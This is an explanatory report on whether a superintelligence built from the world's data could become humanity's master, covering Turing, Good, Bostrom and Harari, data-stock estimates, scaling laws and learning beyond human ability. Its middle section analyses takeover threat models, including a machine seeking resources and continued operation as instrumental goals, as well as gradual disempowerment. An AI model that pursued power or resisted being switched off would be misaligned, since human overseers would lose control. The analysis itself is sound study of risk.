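# Could a genderless superintelligence trained on the world's data become humanity's master?

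## What the claim says and what it assumes

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. People now leave a record of much of what they write, buy, search for and say, and companies use it to build machines that learn. Many people worry that if the record keeps growing and the machines keep improving, one of them will eventually outthink everybody. This machine would have no sex, parents or evolutionary past. It would know people better than they know themselves and would become humanity's master.

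In this report, a "master" has the final say over the decisions that matter, and the people who live under those decisions cannot remove it. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, which would cover almost any influential technology. A bank's credit-scoring program decides who gets a loan, but it isn't a master because the bank can overrule it or switch it off. A chess program can beat every living person, but it isn't a master either because it has no power over anyone.

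### From raw text to a finished system

Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, make this worry pressing today. Building one starts with a very large amount of text, including web pages, books, computer code and transcripts. Software splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

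In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. It receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow. If the text is "the nurse took her blood" and the next word is "pressure", a model that gave "pressure" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and a model that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The parameters come to encode whatever helps with the prediction, including facts that nobody entered by hand, in a form that people find hard to read.

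All this takes compute, meaning both the calculations and the chips and data centres that perform them. Developers plan their spending with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and its amount of training data. These formulas forecast how well a model will guess the next token, but do not directly forecast what it will be able to do.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers also use synthetic data, which models generate, in place of data recorded from people or the world. So "trained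 on the world's data" describes only part of how these systems are made, and whether the other parts can make a system more capable than the people it learned from is a separate dispute.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. An agent is a model connected to software tools and allowed to act over many steps with little human direction. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run it and nobody can withdraw it. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its makers or users intend, and also the work of getting it to do so.

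People often confuse two meanings of "the world's data." It can mean the text and images from which a model acquires general ability, or the personal records (purchases, locations, messages, heart rates) from which a company predicts what a particular person will do. A model could be brilliant at physics without holding records on anyone, and an advertiser could know a customer's habits in detail using software with no general ability. The argument that a superintelligence could become humanity's master relies on both kinds of data, at different steps.

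### The older ideas behind it

The claim has no single founding text, but its oldest part, the idea that machines will take over, came from satire. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its machines for fear that they would overtake it. The mathematician Alan Turing took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He said that intelligent machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler. Turing gave this prediction one sentence and barely explained how it would happen. The scholarly article *Irony with a Point* places the sentence in a passage about emotional reactions to such machines, especially those of intellectuals afraid for their jobs, which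 is a reason not to rely on it as a forecast.

A second warning from the same year is more careful. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing asking where people would stand if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. Even if they kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing expected them to feel greatly humbled. He distinguished a machine that surpasses people from one that they can't switch off, while the modern claim tends to treat them as the same.

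The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could come to surpass humans. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a line that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Today's worry is roughly that this condition won't hold. Good, however, opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological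 Singularity*, he also said it was more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason for some caution about predicted dates.

The current definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect far better than even the most gifted people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He left open what it consists of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they aren't intellects and do badly at many ordinary tasks (for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community).

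*Superintelligence*, a short essay by Bostrom (2009), gives the usual reason for expecting such an intellect to rule: humans owe their dominant position on Earth to their brains, having no special advantage in muscle or teeth. The analogy is suggestive, but it breaks down among humans themselves, because knowing more isn't enough to get millions of people to cooperate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari points out in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that people who understand nuclear physics usually take their orders from experts in ideology or theology. Bostrom's definition partly answers this objection because it includes social skills, so a system that was superb at physics but hopeless at politics wouldn't count as a superintelligence. But that requirement also makes superintelligence harder to reach, and it means that evidence of brilliance in mathematics or coding establishes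 less than it seems to.

Humanity's accumulated record plays little part in any of these texts. In 1998 Bostrom pictured a machine that learned somewhat as a child does, through cameras, microphones and dealings with adults, on hardware and software modelled on the brain. The emphasis on data came from elsewhere. In *The Philosophy of Data*, published in The New York Times in 2013, the columnist David Brooks used the name "data-ism" for the rising cultural assumptions that people should measure everything measurable, that data filters out emotion and ideology, and that it will let people do remarkable things such as predict the future.

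Harari turned this into a theory of political authority in his book *Homo Deus* and related talks. In *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he argues that authority once came from the gods to popes and kings, moved over the last few centuries to the feelings of voters and customers, and is now moving to data and whoever can analyse it. The abstract of a 2016 lecture, *The Rise of Data Religion*, gives the central claim. Dataists believe that if someone had enough biometric data and computing power, they could create an algorithm that understands people much better than people understand themselves, and that elections and free markets would then become obsolete. Harari describes this creed without endorsing it. He expects health to drive the change, because most people will trade privacy for a monitor that can detect the first cancer cell.

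In the same interview, Harari says he thinks there is a good chance that the superior wisdom of algorithms "will be just a myth", and that people will grant them authority anyway, "voluntarily, consensually". His example is a company that rejects a job applicant because of an algorithm's decision that the company can't explain. If he's right, a machine could come to rule without being a superintelligence.

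By the time of *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, Harari had moved closer to Turing's view. In 2023 he was calling AI the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself, and warning that it might end human dominance (Fortune, 2023). Around the time of *Nexus* he stopped calling it a tool. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a piece for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he wrote that a printing press could copy the Bible but not write a new commentary on it, whereas AI can do both and is therefore an agent. (Engineers use that word more narrowly.) He pictures millions or billions of these agents in banks, universities and armies, rather than one giant computer. His contrast between tools and agents seems too sharp, because a program that rules on loans does so because a bank chose to let it, and the bank still has the final say for as long as it can choose otherwise.

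*Nexus* also links data to concentrated power. On a standard account, the Soviet Union failed because officials at the centre couldn't process all the information that reached them, while democracies distributed the work. AI may reverse this, since the amount of information that overwhelms a human planner makes an AI system better. Harari calls this a prominent hypothesis but objects that a centralised AI would still make mistakes, and nothing in such a system would correct them. He also insists that most information is junk and that more of it doesn't add up to truth, which counts against the assumption that a machine trained on more data must be wiser.

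Two statements from late 2026 show the current state of the worry. Daniel Shin, a venture capitalist and fashion executive, comes closest to the whole claim in *AI supremacy*, a December opinion piece in The Korea Times. He combines access to intimate personal data, systems that predict intentions, a handful of powerful owners and a public that stops thinking for itself. He offers little evidence, so the piece is useful mainly as a sample of the mood. The weightier statement came in November from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as TheWrap reported in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, a newer name for Good's explosion. He urged people not to accept a "handover" of society to AI.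 Wang runs one of the laboratories competing to build superintelligence, so he knows the technology well and also has an interest in how the public sees it. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* observed that he does not say whether Meta's own approach belongs to the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

### Five assumptions and three kinds of master

Taken apart, the claim rests on five assumptions:

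1. The world's data can yield a superintelligence.
2. The system would know people well enough to steer them.
3. It would seek to rule, or people would give it rule.
4. Ownership of data and compute by a few makes this easier.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The kind of master determines which of these assumptions the claim needs. A machine might seize control against everyone's wishes, including its owners', which is the literal reading of Turing's sentence. The usual explanation of why it would try involves instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with something else. Resources and continued operation, for example, help with nearly any task.

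People might instead hand control to a machine because they find it convenient to let it decide. Harari describes this, and Wang warns against it. The slow form is called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through many small handovers to AI, without a takeover event.

The master might instead be human, either a government or a few company owners using an obedient machine to rule everyone else. *Nexus* calls a version of this "data colonialism". Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises the idea that control of data would now provide the means to rule the world, as railways and steamships once did for industrial powers.

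| Assumption | A machine seizes control | People hand control to a machine | Owners rule by means of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data can yield superintelligence | Needed, or something close to it | Helps, but trust is enough | Helps, but a large lead over rivals is enough |
| The system can steer people | Helps, though hacking or force might do instead | Helps, since good advice earns trust | Helps, though weapons or wealth might do instead |
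| The system seeks rule, or people give it | It must seek rule | People must give it | Neither, because the owners want to rule |
| A few own the data and compute | Helps | Helps | Needed |
| Nobody stops it | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Only the last assumption is necessary on every route. The third has two halves, and either one is enough. The first, which gets most of the public attention, is nearly essential for a seizure but optional for the other two routes.

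The distinction matters because steps that are each likely can be unlikely to all happen, and because refuting one route doesn't refute the others. For example, if four things must all happen, and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. If any one of three independent routes is enough, and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real routes aren't independent, since they share the fifth assumption.

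Making one route less likely can make another more likely. A perfectly aligned machine, one that did exactly what its owners intended, would never seize control from them, but its obedience would make it easier for them to rule everyone else. A badly aligned machine would threaten its owners too. Harari directs this warning at dictators in particular. He notes that many Roman emperors fell to powerful subordinates and none to a democratic revolution, and argues that an autocrat who installs an AI system is taking on a subordinate he can't control. People who used a machine to rule others could therefore lose power to it.

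The word "genderless" bears on the third assumption. Some people argue that the wish to dominate is a product of sexual competition. Among animals, high rank brought mates and offspring, so evolution favoured those that wanted it, and a machine that has never competed for a mate would have no such desire. If so, the machine would have one less motive to seize control, though people could still hand control to a machine that doesn't want it, and its owners would have ambitions of their own. Others argue that a machine would seek power as a means to its other goals, or that a system trained on human writing would pick up human habits along with human knowledge. Good, writing before today's language models existed, thought that humanity would probably build its ultraintelligent machine "in his own image".

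## How much data the world holds and how much of it a model can use

The usual figure for the world's data comes from IDC, a market research company that publishes a yearly estimate of what it calls the Global DataSphere. Western Digital's *The Next AI Challenge* quotes a recent estimate of 274 zettabytes in 2026 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), rising to more than 718 by 2030. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026), by IDC's chief executive, gives a rate for 2025 instead of a total. The rate is 6.9 petabytes per second (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), or about 218 zettabytes over the year.

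Nobody can measure the total directly, so these figures come from a forecasting model, and companies that sell storage fund some of the research. The hard-drive maker Seagate sponsored the white paper containing IDC's best-known forecast, 175 zettabytes by 2025. IDC's own later estimate was higher. The order of magnitude is probably right, but it's easy to misunderstand what IDC is counting.

### What IDC counts

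IDC (2025) defines the datasphere as the data that people and machines create, capture, replicate and consume in a year, so copies count. If a million people download the same two-gigabyte film, the datasphere grows by two petabytes, but a model has nothing new to learn from. Larini's slides put original content at one-tenth of the total. Much of the data also has no human author. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* reports that IDC expected 90 of the 175 zettabytes to come from sensors and other connected devices.

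Video presumably takes up a large share, since video files are big and IDC includes cameras, phones and home entertainment devices. It's hard to say how large that share is. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) regretted that IDC's estimate for 2018 didn't separate text from images and video.

Most of this data soon disappears. In March 2021, IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* put the data created or copied in 2020 at 64.2 zettabytes, and reported that less than 2 per cent of it survived into 2021. Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2021) gives the example of a Netflix film that is downloaded, watched and then deleted. Storage still falls far short of data production. According to Western Digital, the world's installed storage totals roughly 13 zettabytes, so even if it were all empty, it would hold less than 5 per cent of the data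 produced in 2026. The zettabyte figures therefore don't support worries about an ever-growing record of humanity, because most of the data they count never becomes part of any record.

### How much text people have written

Language models learn mainly from text, and the most careful estimate of how much text exists comes from Villalobos and colleagues, who have since revised their paper with figures for 2024. They started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. They then used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training sets are built, to estimate that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about four bytes, so these middle values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Because each value is uncertain, the researchers ran a simulation that varied all of them, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 per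 cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

A lot of that text is junk, but developers can train on the good part several times before the benefit runs out. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of its revised paper, adjusts for both and estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

At four bytes each, 300 trillion tokens come to 1.2 petabytes. That is about one part in 150 million of the 175 zettabytes that IDC once forecast for 2025, and one part in 230 million of its estimate for 2026. At Larini's rate for 2025, the world generates 1.2 petabytes in under a fifth of a second. The amount of distinct text is smaller still, because the 300 trillion tokens include repeated passes over the same text. Epoch AI estimates that repetition raised its figure by a factor of two to five, which would leave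 roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens that aren't repeats.

| What is counted | Estimate | Size in bytes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data created or copied in 2026 | n/a | 274 zettabytes | Western Digital, quoting IDC |
| Installed storage worldwide | n/a | about 13 zettabytes | Western Digital |
| Text on the whole web, including pages search engines can't reach | 3,100 trillion tokens | 12.4 petabytes | Villalobos and colleagues |
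| Text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 2 petabytes | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Usable public text, counting repeats | 300 trillion tokens | 1.2 petabytes | Epoch AI |
| Text in Common Crawl | 130 trillion tokens | 0.5 petabytes | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Training set of Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | Villalobos and colleagues |

(The text sizes in bytes are arithmetic, at four bytes per token.)

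Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, so a model trained on a hundred-millionth of the world's data can still learn more than a hundred-millionth of what humans know. A second of high-definition video takes up several hundred kilobytes, as much as a short novel, but usually contains much less to learn. The comparison also sets text that people built up over decades against a single year's data.

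Growth rates are more informative. IDC's datasphere grew by about a quarter between 2025 and 2026. Public text seems to grow much more slowly. The method behind the page count suggests that Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, which Villalobos and colleagues find counterintuitive, since people keep making new pages. After considering the number of internet users, posts per user and the rate at which links die, they settled on growth of 0 to 10 per cent a year. So most of the fast-growing data is not the kind that language models learn from.

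### When training sets catch up

Training sets, by contrast, grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. The largest that Villalobos and colleagues list is the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model. That much text would fit on three or four large hard drives. OpenAI and Google didn't report the sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but the researchers inferred about 13 trillion tokens from the compute those models needed. If the trend had continued, the largest sets of 2026 would hold between 60 and 85 trillion tokens, though this is an extrapolation rather than a disclosed figure.

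Training sets more than double each year and will soon catch up with a stock of text that barely grows. Epoch AI's median forecast is that this happens in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. The date depends partly on business decisions. Companies often train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal for their training budget, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. If they do this moderately, the date moves to 2027. If they had done it to an extreme, they would have used up the stock by 2025.

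"Running out" here means that a single training run would use all the usable public text. Developers could train on that text again, but they'd have little more of the same kind to add. Paying people to write more would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They nevertheless expect developers to get round the shortage by using synthetic data, other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token.

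There is good reason not to rely too heavily on the date. The 2022 version of the same forecast had high-quality text running out by 2024. The researchers moved the date back after other teams found that carefully filtered web text can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text during training does little harm. Both findings increased the estimated supply of usable text without any new text being written. The underlying problem is that the quality of text is defined only by how well a model trained on it performs.

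Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, claimed in a livestream that developers had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", as TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reported. Taken literally, this is wrong, since the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 are 5 per cent of the usable stock Epoch AI estimates. It is more plausible that developers are running out of good text. On the revised paper's strictest assumption, that only the best tenth of Common Crawl is worth having, the archive contains about 13 trillion good tokens, fewer than Llama 3 used. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, makes roughly this argument in 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a Korean newspaper article from January 2026. He thinks models have been through most of the public web, and that adding more now brings in mainly duplicates and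 low-quality reworked text.

### From a web page to a training set

Public text goes through several filters before a model learns from it. One is whether a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, can reach it. Many sites now try to keep AI companies' crawlers out, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should stay away. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some sites also refuse the connection. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79 per cent of large news sites block AI crawlers, although it doesn't name the surveys behind the number. News sites are a small part of the web, but they carry a lot of careful, current writing. Blocking doesn't remove the copies that archives made earlier, so developers lose access to more new journalism than old unless they pay for it.

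Software then strips out the layout code and scripts, which make a typical page 10 to 20 times larger than its plain text. Next it removes duplicates, such as the same press release on hundreds of sites, by finding documents that share long runs of words. Without this step, much of a model's training would be on boilerplate.

The remaining text still varies widely in quality. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marion and colleagues (2023) used ordinary filters to cut raw Common Crawl text to a fifth of its size, then ranked the rest by perplexity, a measure of how badly another model predicts a piece of text. Keeping half of the filtered text, or a tenth of the original, gave the best results. Adding the discarded text apparently brought no gain over repeating the best tenth. From this and similar evidence, Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10 to 40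 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

A newer problem is that people didn't write all of this text. Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports that in a random sample of 10,000 web pages from July 2026, one in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third, according to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026). Pew's method relies on linguistic patterns that human writers can also produce, so the exact numbers are less certain than the trend. Developers who want a record of human thought can rely less and less on collecting new pages.

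The web is also an uneven sample of humanity. About a sixth of the world's people live in China, but *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up just 1.3 per cent of web content. The Chinese government now treats data as strategic infrastructure and plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. People who write little online, in any language, contribute little to the web or to such datasets.

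Developers also look for text outside the web. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* describes AI companies buying used books in 2026, in orders of 1,000 to a million. If a book averages 80,000 words, even a million books hold only about 0.1 trillion tokens, less than 1 per cent of Llama 3's training set. Presumably the companies want books because they are long, edited and often missing from the web.

### Private records

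The biggest stock of unused text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), mostly in content that search engines can't index, and that messaging apps hold about as much again. Adding both to a high estimate for the indexed web gives about three quadrillion tokens. Training sets are growing so quickly that using all this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

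The researchers doubt that developers will use most of it. Training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also worse training material than the average web page, and rival companies hold the data separately. I think this last objection is weaker than it sounds, because Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, four of the five services the paper names. But WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the people in the conversation can read them, so even Meta can't use a large part of that stock.

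This estimate excludes company files and medical records. They're valuable because they show how people do skilled work, which the public web mostly doesn't, but they're hard to collect. IDC found that about 90 per cent of the data companies generated in 2025 was unstructured, meaning documents, recordings and images rather than database entries, and that a lot of it was stored in separate systems.

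A model can use a private file without training on it. For example, a hospital can give a model a patient's record and ask it for a summary, and this doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Pictures, sensors and conversations

Images and video record things that people rarely write down, such as how a cup falls off a table. To compare them with text, Epoch AI counts an image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens. On that basis, the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video, which is about 1.4 million years of footage. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that this isn't enough to prevent a data shortage. That conclusion depends heavily on the number of tokens assigned to each image or second of video, and 30 tokens per second seems low for learning how objects move. Villalobos and colleagues also cite evidence that training on an even mix of text and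 another kind of data can help with both, but nobody has established how much a large amount of video improves a model's reasoning in words.

Scientific instruments and sensors produce far more data than that. The paper quotes a forecast that genomics alone would produce between 2 million and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, at least a thousand times the size of the usable text. So far this kind of data hasn't proved useful for training language models, according to Epoch AI. It may be very useful for specialised systems, such as those that predict the effect of a mutation.

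Conversations with chatbots are the one new source that grows as people use AI. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, about three times the size of Llama 3's training set. Most of that is synthetic data, written by the model itself. What people type is scarcer and probably more valuable, because it includes real problems and complaints about wrong answers. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that models will probably need to learn from users, sensors or experiments at some point to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

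No existing system fits the description "trained on the world's accumulated data". The phrase is closest to the truth for good public writing, most of which developers may already have used. It is badly wrong about private life and the large part of human experience that nobody records. Good human text is growing slowly, and models write a growing share of new web pages, which counts against the idea that a machine will surpass humanity simply because the record keeps growing. Further progress will have to depend more on what developers do with the text they already have and on what systems can learn without it.

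## Whether learning from human records can lead beyond human ability

More text makes a language model better at predicting text, but each addition helps less than the one before. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

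L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty a model gets for its next-token predictions. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the part that comes from too little text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and the two exponents set how fast each part shrinks as N and D grow. E is the loss that no model can get below, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way.

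Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann's team trained. The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fitting program stopped too early. Its constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team actually used for Chinchilla.

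Epoch AI estimates that the usable stock of public text is twenty times the size of Llama 3's training set. Using all of it would divide the data term of the loss by about 3 (20^0.3658 ≈ 3), from 0.032 to 0.011, but would leave the floor at 1.8172. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the total loss would fall from 1.893 to 1.872, and the typical probability it assigns to the correct next token would rise from 15.1 to 15.4 per cent.

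That calculation extrapolates far beyond the 500 billion tokens of the original experiments. Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which need no expertise, so a tiny improvement in the average could reflect a large improvement on the few tokens that require knowledge of physics. Still, the formula gives no reason to expect that training on the rest of the web would greatly improve a model already trained on the best of it.

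### When the text runs out

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its main advice held up. But the law dates from a period when developers had more text than they had the compute to train on, and it assumes every token is new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) drops that assumption. It splits D into the number of unique tokens, U, and the number of passes over them, so four passes over 10 trillion unique tokens give a D of 40 trillion. It then examines how low the loss can go when U is fixed and compute is unlimited.

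Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated the value of repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). With their constant rounded, U tokens repeated R times after the first pass are worth about as much as this many new tokens:

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Four passes over the text (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, nearly as good as new material. Forty passes are worth about 15 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, endless repetition would therefore divide the data term by less than 3.

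Even this is too optimistic for ordinary training methods. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) points out that the formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The paper finds that two methods help. One is stronger regularisation, which uses penalties to keep the parameters from fitting the text too closely, and the other is ensembling, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reproduced an earlier recipe and found that it would stop improving at around 10^18 to 10^19 calculations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model uses. With ensembling, the loss kept falling as compute increased.

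Developers can therefore use compute to make up for some of the missing text. But all these methods still train models to predict human writing better, so they don't settle whether such a model can surpass the writers.

### Whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

There is a simple argument that learning from human records can't lead beyond human ability. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote next, including their mistakes. If most people who discuss a chess position recommend the wrong move, the model that predicts them best will recommend it too.

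Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Scientists writing up an experiment only have to record what happened, but someone predicting their paper would have to work out the result. He's right that the training task isn't limited to human ability, but training may not bring a model anywhere near perfect prediction. A model can greatly reduce its prediction errors by learning grammar and common facts, without learning to predict the results of experiments.

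Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model that imitates experts does better than everyone in its training data. They first proved a version of the objection. If all the experts answer the same questions equally often, and the model copies the resulting mixture of answers exactly, its score is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's. For example, if three experts would score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the model scores 0.5.

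The result changes if the model's temperature is lowered, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely answers until the model nearly always gives its first choice. If a hundred players each find the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of six bad moves at random, a model that copies them exactly also plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature close to zero, the model in effect takes a vote among the players and plays the best move nearly every time, because each bad move has only a 10 per cent share.

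Zhang and colleagues tested this with small models trained on games from the chess site Lichess. The models saw only the moves, written as text, and weren't given the rules. The three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if a model failed five times to produce a legal move. At very low temperature, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from.

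The third model didn't get above 1500. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, which voting removes. The gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players involves more than random blunders. Players rated 1500 miss many of the same things as each other, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. The moves in the third training set were less varied, which fits this explanation.

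Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can outperform the sources it learns from. They invented a fictional world, gave simulated experts different pieces of knowledge about it, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. The first way is the averaging seen in chess. When each of 100 experts got only a fifth of the facts right but made different errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly.

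Another way is to rely on whoever knows the subject. This works even if most people share a misconception, provided that experts write more about their own field than others do. For two experts, a and b, the exact condition is that the average of the following product is above zero:

(a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the writing − b's share)

The condition is that the better expert on a question also writes more about it. Surgery textbooks probably meet this condition, but political arguments online often won't, because who posts depends on confidence and free time.

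The remaining way is to combine facts that no single person has put together. One expert might know a composer's home town, and another might know which river runs through it. A model that has learned both facts in a form it can chain together could name the river in the composer's home town, although neither expert could. How far this goes depends on how much follows from what people have already written. That could be a lot, because no scientist can read more than a small fraction of the literature.

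The simple version of the objection therefore fails because models can pool knowledge. A chatbot competent in law, chemistry and Portuguese already has broader knowledge than any one person. But these experiments are little evidence that a model could outthink the best specialists in their own fields. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

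### Learning from results instead of examples

Programs that play Go surpassed humans without relying on human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters and the rules of the game. Its training repeated four steps:

1. A neural network looks at the position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
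2. A search program uses those estimates to try out about 1,600 continuations. Looking ahead gives a better choice of move than the network's first guess.
3. The system plays whole games against itself this way, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess comes closer to the search's choice, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.

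The improved network then makes the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The procedure doesn't use human play, so human skill doesn't limit it. But it needs a perfect simulator and a score that nobody can dispute, and few human activities have either.

In mathematics and programming, a language model can learn from its own attempts. A developer can give it a problem with a known answer, let it make 16 attempts and check each one automatically. If a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and four are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the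 problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method of this kind, and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

If all 16 attempts fail, however, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, suspected that this limits the method to what the pretrained model could already do with luck. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. On that evidence, training made existing abilities reliable without adding new ones. The models they studied were small by today's standards,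 and a developer can avoid part of this limit by starting with easy problems and making them harder as the model improves. Reliability is also important because a long proof needs hundreds of correct steps in a row.

Checking also makes synthetic data useful. A model can write thousands of attempted proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. The software rejects flawed proofs, and developers can train the next model on the ones that pass. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that people must still confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the problem they care about, because Lean confirms only that the code proves that statement.

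David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to extend the approach to everything else. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that systems that learn only from human data will reach the limits of that data, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own actions and the consequences. The scores would come from real-world measurements, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or exam results for a tutor.

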